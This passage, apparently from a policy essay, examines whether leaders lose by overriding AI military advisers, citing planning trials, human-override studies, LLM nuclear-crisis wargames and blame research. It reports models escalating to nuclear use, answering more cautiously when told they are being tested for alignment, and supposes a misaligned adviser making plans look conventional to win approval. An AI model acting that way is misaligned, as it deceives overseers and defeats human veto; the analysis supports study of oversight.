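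Experts disagree about how worrying this is. *Returning to ARC*, a forum post about alignment research, gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Others have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because current strategies seemed likely to be enough. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail many times and learn each time, since no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. This argument is reasonable for commercial AI, where a company can withdraw a faulty model and train a better one, but weaker for a military adviser in wartime, because one piece of malign advice might lose the war before anyone could learn from it.

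## Whether overriding a better adviser costs battles

Step 1 of the argument is that overriding a better adviser loses more than it gains on ordinary decisions. This holds only if the AI plans better than the people it advises and those people are poor at spotting its mistakes. The US Air Force has compared AI planners with human staff, and other researchers have measured what happens when judges, merchants and bankers overrule an algorithm. None of this evidence comes from a political leader rejecting an AI's advice in a war, so it supports step 1 better for some decisions than for others.

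### AI planners against human staff

In 2025 the Air Force ran three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies built planning tools in about two weeks, and the Air Force compared the tools' output with that of human staff.

DASH-2, held in July, tested the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for an already identified target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the staff produced 3 courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced 10 in roughly 8 seconds, making the AI about 400 times faster per plan. But not all of the AI's plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather.

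The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), puts the software's accuracy "on par" with that of humans and says one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 70 percent of 6,000 plans are valid, 1,800 are not, and no staff could find them all in the time available. So even when an AI plans no better than people, its mistakes can be harder to catch because it produces so many plans.

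In DASH-3, held in September, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain faced harder problems, such as moving aircraft after damage to their home base or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans. The humans typically took about 19 minutes and the AI systems less than one. On these figures, a commander who replaced the best system's plan with the staff's would have halved the chance of having a workable plan.

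The comparison is less fair than it looks. It sets the best of several tools, at 97 percent, against typical human performance, at 48 percent. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme behind the trials, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately stressed the humans and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their usual training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of the real data. The staff had to absorb these from about 20 pages of briefing papers, while the company with the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could process them.

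The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Weather had caused some of the AI's errors in DASH-2, so leaving part of it out may have improved the software's results. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

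Even if the 97 and 48 percent figures were exactly right, many vetoes would do less harm than the gap between them suggests. A commander who rejects one of the AI's plans can ask for another instead of using the staff's, since the tool writes ten plans in eight seconds. If the next one is nearly as good, rejecting the first does very little harm. The large losses come when people insist on a plan of their own or when arguing uses up time they needed to act.

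Trials in 2026 did more to integrate these tools than to show how good they are. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, describes an exercise that combined software from earlier DASH events. In July the Army tested its own planning tool, COA-GPT, at Fort Irwin in California. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that the tool is meant to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but does not compare the quality of the plans. The latest DASH had a crew led by a Space Force member and rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no scores comparing humans with AI for that event.

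More useful tests may be coming. Ohlund told Henley that future experiments would present ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", which is closer to what a political leader faces. In October, Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reported plans for simulated wargames pitting service members against an AI-controlled opponent, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Wargames with a winner would be better evidence about battles than a judge's verdict that a plan is viable.

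The AI's advantage is less clear when the planning problem is broader. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game about a Pacific campaign at the US Army War College in July 2025. One team asked Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network, to help with its plan. The resulting plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. Thirty minutes into the game the players realised it was flawed, and one of them still said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost because it had not overruled the AI.

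In another exercise that month, officers drafted an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first one, but nobody can say which would have worked better. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also argue that generative AI cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent, but two games with GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

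The evidence that AI plans better than people is therefore strongest for tasks like matching weapons to targets and rerouting aircraft. These are ordinary decisions in step 1's sense, but presidents and defence ministers rarely make them. If overriding the AI loses battles at this level, it will mostly be officers who override it and suffer the consequences.

### How well people choose what to overrule

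A veto can still improve results if leaders can tell mistaken plans from sound ones well enough. In the earlier example, the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, so a leader must be 19 times as likely to reject a mistaken plan as a sound one for vetoes to help as often as they hurt. Studies suggest that most people who work with algorithms fall far short of that ratio.

The most discouraging result comes from American courts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studies judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail and can override an algorithm's recommendation. It finds that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The comparison is hard to make because a court learns how a defendant behaves on release only if the judge releases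 them, and much of the paper addresses this problem.

A judge who overrides at random is as likely to reject sound advice as mistaken advice. If rejecting sound advice does as much harm as following mistaken advice, that judge does worse by overriding an adviser that is right more than half the time than by deferring to it.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm when they overrode it, on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that they did this by making more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and by reacting less strongly to highly salient events. A political leader often has information that an AI lacks, such as what an ally said in private. But wartime leaders also have to make decisions days after a terrible and very public loss, when it must be difficult not to overreact. Voters also don't choose presidents for their skill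 at overriding algorithms, so we can't assume that a president would do it as well as these judges.

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports a similar finding at a car parts retailer, but with a different explanation. Merchants could override a data-driven tool, and their overrides cut profitability by 5.77 percent overall. The losses came from mature and declining products, while overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing. A likely reason is that the tool had plenty of data about old products but little about newer ones, and the merchants knew things about the newer ones that weren't in the data yet.

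This pattern matters more for war than the average does. An air patrol that the AI has planned thousands of times resembles a mature product, while the first weeks of a war against an enemy with new weapons are more like a growing one. If the comparison holds, the veto would do most harm on routine decisions and might be worth using on new ones. But humans need some relevant knowledge that the AI lacks, and they have fewer sources of such knowledge if the AI reads every intelligence report.

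At least one study found no clear harm from overriding. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues worked with a large German savings bank and trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. It was right 73 percent of the time on test data. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's rating of the risk, and had the final say on whether to recommend investing. Their recommendations differed from the AI's about 30 percent of the time but were only 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

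If the AI was also right 73 percent of the time on the loans these bankers saw, we can estimate roughly how well they chose what to overrule. To change 30 of every 100 recommendations and end up 3 points worse, they must have reversed about 16.5 sound ones and 13.5 mistaken ones. So they overruled about 23 percent of the sound advice and 50 percent of the mistaken advice. They did have skill, since they were about twice as likely to override a mistaken recommendation as a sound one, and because the AI was wrong so often, that skill was nearly enough to break even.

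The result would change if the same bankers had an AI that was right 95 percent of the time. If they still overruled 23 percent of its sound advice and half its mistakes, then in every 100 recommendations they would reverse about 21.5 good ones and fix 2.5 bad ones, a net loss of 19. They might override less once they saw how good the AI was. These figures are only an illustration, because the study used just 24 different loans and Yang and colleagues treat the accuracy result as secondary. But they show how a study can find overrides harmless even though overrides could hurt a leader whose adviser is far better than the bank's.

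The most encouraging evidence comes from a field experiment with loan officers. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Tian Lu, who studies information systems there, reports that officers working with an already accurate algorithm made better decisions than officers or the algorithm alone. They followed it in most cases. The gains came from a few cases where its reasons seemed to contradict each other, which officers took as a sign that something had gone wrong. Officers who could see the factors behind each recommendation didn't disagree much more often, but they chose their disagreements better, rejecting fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more risky ones. Officers who disagreed too much made decisions worse.

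So step 1 isn't true of every human with a veto. People can improve on a better adviser if they overrule it rarely and for a reason they can identify. A defence minister could ask for the same kind of explanation and look for contradictions in it. This would help catch mistaken advice, though a misaligned adviser could presumably keep its reasons consistent.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general reason for hope. It re-analyses the 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the humans were better than the AI, combining them tended to improve results, but when the AI was better, adding a human made results worse. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, which counts against vetoes.

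Berger and colleagues noticed that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 decisions and never told participants whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30. The uncertainty range for the second estimate includes zero, and no study had deliberately varied the feedback, so something else about those experiments might explain the difference.

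More practice would not necessarily preserve the veto, either. In three studies with data on each decision, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow an AI that outperformed them, as long as they had informative signals to learn from. A leader who learned this way would get better results on ordinary decisions but would override the AI less often, and the habit of refusing would weaken.

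Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn little from feedback that is noisy, late or hard to interpret. A loan officer finds out fairly soon whether a borrower has repaid, but a president who rejects a plan for a naval blockade may not know for ten years whether that was a mistake, and historians may still disagree after fifty.

### Whether strategy gives an AI enough to learn from

The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a broader reason to doubt that success in business or in tactical trials will carry over to war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier and better, but it depends on good data and on someone's judgment about what matters. For example, a weather forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much you mind getting wet.

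Companies have data and agreed goals because they operate within stable institutions. Markets, technical standards, courts and contracts make customers and suppliers fairly predictable, and managers can agree that they want more profit. War removes much of this. Enemies bluff, hide information and change their behaviour because the other side has learned to predict it. Wars are also rare, so a predictive system has few examples of the cases where accuracy matters most. Lindsay points out that the outbreak of a war suggests that at least one side has already misread the balance of power or interests, since otherwise both would have preferred a deal.

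Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. Some of his objections are weaker now than when he wrote, when ChatGPT was new. For example, one condition was that the task shouldn't need long chains of reasoning or wide background knowledge, which today's models handle far better. War still has trouble meeting other conditions: the task should provide clear feedback on a clearly defined goal, there should be many past examples, and what the AI learns about shouldn't change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as its supporters expect, the last condition will be harder to meet.

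He also recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile defence system. Parnas argued that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before the war in which it first had to work. An AI's advice on how to fight a major power has the same problem, however well the AI does on smaller tasks.

Lindsay argues that AI works where armies have turned their problems into stable ones, as in much of logistics, administration and intelligence. If he is right, the DASH tools should do best on tidy problems with clean data. The winning company's work on the spreadsheets fits this well.

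However, what makes strategy hard for an AI makes it hard for people too. Generals don't have more wars to learn from than the AI does, and most politicians take office with none. If experience teaches so little about strategy, the human leader may be just as bad at it and less well informed. Lindsay's argument instead casts doubt on whether anyone could know how much better the AI is. So nobody can calculate how much a state would lose by overriding the AI on a decision such as whether to open a second front, because that requires the AI's error rate and there is no agreed way to count its errors.

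### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI handles such decisions by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the 2024 study by Rivera and others mentioned earlier, all five models escalated, although Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common. The same year, Lamparth and others compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

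In the most detailed recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender through conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

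Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position.

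In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Claude won all its games without deadlines but only a third of those with them. In one game, Claude held a commanding lead with one turn left and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude had predicted its opponents well in the open-ended games, so a leader relying on its record would have had little warning of this mistake. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

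If a human leader had vetoed every nuclear strike by GPT-5.2 in the deadline games, the leader would probably have lost more of them. But a victory counts in these games even if it was won with nuclear weapons, and most real leaders would also want to know how many people had died and what the rest of the world would do next. Whether the veto would have been a disadvantage depends on the leader's goals, which the game's designer had already chosen.

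The aims given to a model may matter a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. When the AI players set their own agendas, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in other ways, including letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They don't claim to know which difference was responsible.

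If they are right about the aims, a civilian who wants restraint might do more by changing the AI's instructions than by rejecting its plans. Some apparently military advice would also contain a political choice that somebody made earlier, perhaps without noticing.

Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 21 to about 7 when he added one sentence telling the models that he was testing them for alignment with human values. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 models, but with the extra sentence, civilian casualties became the most important for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, and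 they didn't consistently give more to civilian lives.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

Sometimes the advice changes even when the question stays the same. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries and framings, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 percent across models. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the questions. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for some of the disagreement, but the order shouldn't affect sound advice.

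A leader who asks an AI the same question twice may get conflicting recommendations, which makes it unclear what deferring to the AI would mean. The same decision could count as a veto if the leader asked only once, but as taking the AI's advice if a second answer recommended it. Asking several times and looking for agreement would be sensible, although the answers could all agree and still be wrong.

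A leader also can't judge advice by its tone. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with teams of students in four crisis exercises. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, yet in the exercises with two rounds, they chose more severe actions in the second. They picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. These rates are weak evidence of who was right, because the students can't be assumed to be expert strategists and the study didn't measure the quality of the choices.

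These simulations can't show what a leader loses by overriding an AI, since they have no correct answers to compare with the leader's choice. They also don't show that a future AI couldn't judge crises better than people. But they make it hard to believe that the general-purpose models tested are already the superior strategic advisers assumed in step 1. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that no wargame using language models should influence planning or crisis response unless its users can produce an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument for its safety. He thinks wargames are good for exposing an AI's failures, but that doing well in them doesn't prove a model is safe to rely on.

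### Civilian judgment and the Iraq troop estimate

Eliot Cohen's work on wartime leaders suggests that civilian intrusion can improve strategy, even when the generals know far more about fighting. If so, the average effect of overruling a bail algorithm would be a poor guide to what happens when a prime minister overrules a military expert in wartime.

Cohen's cases are persuasive about what good leaders can do, but he chose leaders who had succeeded. A fair test would include politicians who interfered just as much and made things worse. Only his point that war is political even in its details still applies when the adviser is better than any general. Experts don't decide what a war is for, so they can give a good answer to the wrong question.

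The dispute over troops for Iraq in 2003 is harder to classify. General Shinseki estimated that several hundred thousand soldiers would be needed, and the civilians at the Pentagon seemed to make the kind of mistake that step 1 predicts when they dismissed his estimate. The United States invaded with far fewer soldiers, lost control of much of the country, and fought there for years. American troop numbers never rose much above 170,000, even during the surge of 2007.

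But nobody knows what would have happened with the larger force. The occupation authorities also dissolved the Iraqi army in May 2003, which left many armed men without work. More American troops might have contained the consequences or given the insurgents more targets. If Shinseki's estimate was wrong too, as some of the research suggests, the civilians may have lost nothing by rejecting it, even if their reasons were bad.

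Even an AI that forecast the occupation's troop requirement perfectly would have left President Bush to decide whether to invade. A government that believed Shinseki's estimate could reasonably have sent several hundred thousand soldiers, or decided that the war wasn't worth that many and stayed out. If Bush had accepted the AI's forecast and cancelled the invasion, he would have been using its advice, even if the AI had also drawn up an excellent plan for winning.

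## How visible losses turn a legal right into an unused one

A leader who overrules an AI takes a personal risk as well as a military one. If people notice the losses that vetoes cause but not the disasters they avert (step 2), leaders have a reason to stop using the veto even where it would help the state. The erosion in step 4 can then start without any foreign rival.

### Blame for refusing and blame for approving

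Suppose an AI recommends a plan to clear a mined strait and gives it a 95 percent chance of success. The president rejects it in favour of a slower plan, and the navy loses ten ships. Nobody can prove that the AI's plan would have worked, but the AI's record makes that a reasonable guess, and the public knows that the president rejected it. If the president had approved the AI's plan and it had failed, the president could have cited the 95 percent estimate, said that any sensible person would have followed such advice, and shared the blame with the officers who endorsed it, the company that built the software and the analysts who supplied the data.

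If the president rejects a plan that would have failed, no one sees it fail. The plan looks as good as it did on the day of the refusal, and critics may even count the veto as a mistake.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect a leader's choices. Assume that following a mistaken plan does as much harm as rejecting a sound one. The state then does best if the leader vetoes any plan that is more likely than not to be mistaken. But suppose the leader takes all the blame for a harmful veto, a quarter of the blame for following bad advice, and no credit for averting a disaster. A leader who cared only about blame would veto a plan only if

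0.25 × (chance that the plan is mistaken) > 1 × (chance that the plan is sound).

This requires the chance of a mistake to exceed 80 percent, so a leader who was 70 percent sure that the plan was wrong would approve it anyway. If a mistaken plan did ten times as much harm as losing a sound one, a veto would serve the state whenever the chance of a mistake was above 9 percent, but this leader would not veto until it reached 29 percent. The figures are hypothetical, and most leaders care about more than blame, but the gap would affect even a leader who was very good at spotting mistakes.

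The same asymmetry makes the AI's record look better than it is. The leader in the earlier example vetoes 9.5 of the adviser's 95 sound plans and 2 of its 5 mistaken ones. The armed forces therefore carry out 85.5 sound plans and 3 mistaken ones, and anyone who counts the results will conclude that the AI is right 96.6 percent of the time, when the true figure is 95. If the leader vetoed all five mistaken plans, the AI would have a perfect record and the vetoes would look pointless.

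Vetoes sometimes earn leaders credit, as when President Bush's supporters credited him for the Iraq surge after violence fell. But Bush had replaced his commanders' plan with a more ambitious one, and people could see it succeed. A veto of malign advice would usually only stop something, leaving no visible success for people to credit.

Psychologists call part of this problem outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the person knew at the time. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people thought worse of a doctor's decision to perform a risky operation if the patient died, even though the doctor had known the same facts about the risk in either case. Outcome bias hurts anyone who makes a risky decision, including a leader who defers. For step 2 to hold, people must also blame someone who ignored advice more for a bad outcome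 than someone who followed it.

The best evidence comes from medicine. Bernstein and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 50 percent held the radiologist liable if the AI had missed it too, and 72.9 percent did if the AI had flagged it. For cancer, the figures were 63.5 and 78.7 percent. Bernstein warns in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could be worse off than one who had no AI.

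The jurors may have been fair. If the AI found the bleed, a careful radiologist could probably have found it too, so the AI's answer is some evidence that the radiologist who missed it was careless. Voters could reason the same way about a president who missed something the AI found.

A second experiment better shows how much protection agreeing with an AI provides. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German physicians. Each read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose, which was either standard or unusual. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

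Americans rated a doctor who accepted standard advice 5.45 on average and one who rejected it 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting scored about the same (5.16 and 5.03). Among doctors who gave the same dose, those who followed the AI's advice scored about 0.4 points higher than those who went against it, whether the dose was unusual (5.16 versus 4.74) or standard (5.45 versus 5.03). In each of the two German groups, ordinary adults and physicians, only one of these two differences was statistically clear.

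The effect is modest. Even the doctors who rejected standard advice scored above the midpoint of the scale, so most people didn't think them outrageous. But the pattern is a problem for the veto, because it suggests that a leader who rejects a strange plan will get little extra blame, and that the riskiest plan to reject is a conventional one that the generals also like. A misaligned adviser that wanted its plan approved would have a strong reason to make it look conventional.

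Blame also depends on what people know about the AI and how careful the person who overruled it was. When Bernstein and colleagues told jurors that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. In a follow-up described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of jurors faulted a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI flagged it, while 53 percent faulted one who looked twice. Publishing an AI's error rate might therefore protect a leader from some blame, but that protection would shrink as the AI improved and its error rate fell.

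People who work with an AI may also worry less about blame once they get used to it. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, a study of chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, reports that some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overruling it. They knew the patient's history, which the software didn't have. Patients and other members of the public in the study expected people to become less tolerant of errors as confidence in the software grew.

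Decision-makers may also find it slightly harder to shift blame onto an AI than onto a human adviser. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), an experiment on selfish and generous decisions, found that people who followed advice shifted more responsibility onto a human adviser than onto an AI. The difference was tiny and didn't change how much participants punished the decision-maker.

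None of these experiments involved a politician or a war. Jurors are supposed to be impartial, but many of the voters a president answers to decided long ago whether they like the president.

### How far the public wants presidents to defer

In June 2019 the political scientists Krebs, Ralston and Rapport asked 1,921 Americans what a president should do when he disagrees with senior officers. Nearly 40 percent said he should approve a mission the officers support, even if he thinks it isn't worthwhile. More than 50 percent said he should reject a mission they oppose, even if he thinks it is worthwhile. Just over 45 percent said he should follow the officers' advice on how to use forces on the battlefield, whether or not he agrees.

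These answers show weak support for the right to be wrong, but that matters less for a veto, which is mostly a refusal to act. About 60 percent of respondents did not want the president to approve a mission against his own judgment, and the public was more willing to let officers stop a war than start one. A president who went to war against an AI's advice would probably get less sympathy than one who declined a war the AI had recommended.

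Party loyalty strongly affected the answers. In 2019, with Donald Trump in office, 46.5 percent of Democrats but only 30.3 percent of Republicans wanted the president to approve a mission that the officers backed but he doubted. Under Barack Obama, Republicans had been the more deferential party. In a 2013 survey, 34 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats chose the option that a wartime president should "basically follow the advice of the generals". When Krebs and colleagues repeated the question in 2019, 11 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats chose it.

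So people seem to favour deference when they distrust the president, and a president who overrules an adviser can expect some protection from loyal supporters, largely regardless of whether the veto was wise. Blame for a veto is therefore less automatic than step 2 implies, at least in a country as divided as the United States.

The pattern only partly reversed again when Joe Biden took office. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Krebs and Ralston report that Democrats became much less deferential, as they had expected, but Republicans became only slightly more so. They think Republicans changed so little because right-wing politicians and commentators had spent months attacking the generals.

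Over a longer period, deference has grown in both parties. Krebs and Ralston (2021), in *More Deferential but Also More Political*, put questions from a 1998–99 survey to a new sample of 913 people. The share who agreed that high-ranking civilians should have the final say on using force had fallen from 53 to 43 percent. Between the two surveys, the United States had fought long and disappointing wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Krebs and Ralston speculate that trust in the military survived these wars because civilian politicians took more of the blame. If they are right, an adviser can keep its reputation through a failed war while the politicians lose theirs, which supports step 2 better than any of the medical experiments.

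It is less clear that people who defer to generals would defer to an AI. In the 2019 survey, the strongest predictor of deference to officers was deference to civilian experts, so the survey may have partly measured a general respect for expertise, which could extend to an AI with a good record. But in 2021 more than three-quarters of respondents said they trusted officers because they are good at their jobs and because they put the country first. An AI could earn trust in its competence by giving good advice, but it would be harder to persuade people that it puts the country first.

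Pollsters don't seem to have asked whether a president should follow an AI's military advice against his or her own judgment. Until somebody does, Echevarria's prediction that politicians will defer to better analysis out of fear for their careers rests on an analogy with generals and doctors.

### How a veto falls out of use

A leader who wants to avoid blame can keep formal authority and let real authority move to the adviser. This could happen through several small changes, each made for a sensible reason. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from targeting, where officers decide, and it may not apply to presidents and ministers.

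Requiring leaders to explain their vetoes in writing would help later reviewers learn from them. But if approval needs no explanation, refusing becomes more work than agreeing, and it leaves a document for critics to quote. No government appears to require this yet. The evidence is about incentives and comes from the radiologists. A second look cut the share of people who found the radiologist at fault from 75 to 53 percent. A defence minister who saw that result would want a second staff review on file before refusing anything, and would often run out of time to get one.

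In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, suggests that approving a strike should require a justification. Anyone authorising one would first state in a sentence why this target qualifies at this moment. He concedes that people under pressure may come to treat the rule as a formality.

Having less time to decide also weakens a veto, and the evidence for this is stronger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), staff in past conflicts took hours to list proposed targets and check them against an operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran in February 2026, Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes. Reviewers didn't get the time this saved. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours,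 or about one every 86 seconds. Nobody had to approve targets at that pace, because many people checked them in parallel and some of the work was done earlier. But officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry said that the order for the assault left less time to finalise targets.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, also complains that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

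All of this evidence is about targeting. A president deciding on a blockade would usually have days, and nobody has shown that AI has shortened that time. But civilian leaders set the pace in February, which reduced other people's chances to object, and they could reduce their own in the same way. If an AI revised a campaign plan every hour, a version that waited three days for the president's questions would be out of date, and an aide might reasonably propose that the president approve the plan in outline and leave the revisions to the staff.

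Approval can also become the default because it takes less effort. Talbert gives the example of a screen on which approving a target takes one click and questioning it takes five. He considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the strikes on Iran, made a similar assumption beforehand. The Los Angeles Times reports that they expected Maven to warn them about out-of-date intelligence, and that it isn't clear why.

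People can even follow an AI that they know to be wrong. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes January 2026 research from the Wharton business school, which found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results and sometimes relied on answers they knew were mistaken. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". The finding isn't specific to soldiers, so it may apply equally to a tired minister reading a summary.

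Deferring to the computer is sometimes right, though. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches them from a carrier. The flight computer sets the correct angle, and a pilot who tries to help makes a crash more likely. The manual therefore tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" and watch closely. But the Navy can test a catapult launch thousands of times, and everybody agrees on what a good launch is. The danger is that governments will copy the rule for decisions where neither is true.

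By the time a leader sees a plan, the AI may already have removed the alternatives. Talbert calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander who can see several targets gives the system's suggestion too much weight and picks the wrong one. In the triage trap, the system shows only one target, so the commander never learns of the others. More scepticism helps with automation bias but does little about the triage trap, because the commander has nothing to compare the target with.

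Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI was watching a hotel's cameras for a person who slipped out of a side door with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted others with more confident matches. An analyst found the person only after another sensor suggested they had left the building. The analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised an uneven walk. This is one anecdote, and newer systems might well do better, but recovery in this case took an independent clue and someone who still knew how to search without the AI.

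Finally, people who stop doing a task get worse at it. The clearest recent evidence again comes from doctors. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues found that endoscopists detected precancerous growths in about 28 percent of unaided colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in about 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Among military users, loss of skill is still mostly a worry. Admiral Pierre Vandier of France, NATO's commander for transformation, told Defense One in March 2026 that people who use AI a lot will use their brains differently and need to stay able to criticise its output. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon was maintaining its users' skills or even monitoring AI's effects on them.

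The US military has also lost people who could have objected, although AI was not the cause. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 staff, according to the Los Angeles Times. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one.

Political leaders have less skill to lose, since few could ever plan a campaign. The successful ones in Cohen's account had practice at questioning experts, and their experts could argue back. A president whose staff has only ever edited the AI's plans may ask good questions and get the AI's own reasoning in reply. Vetoes would then become less accurate as well as rarer, and the loss of accuracy would strengthen the case for not using them. If the leader in the numerical example caught only 20 percent of mistakes instead of 40, while still rejecting 10 percent of sound plans, the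 net loss would rise from 7.5 to 8.5 plans in every 100.

### When deference fails in public

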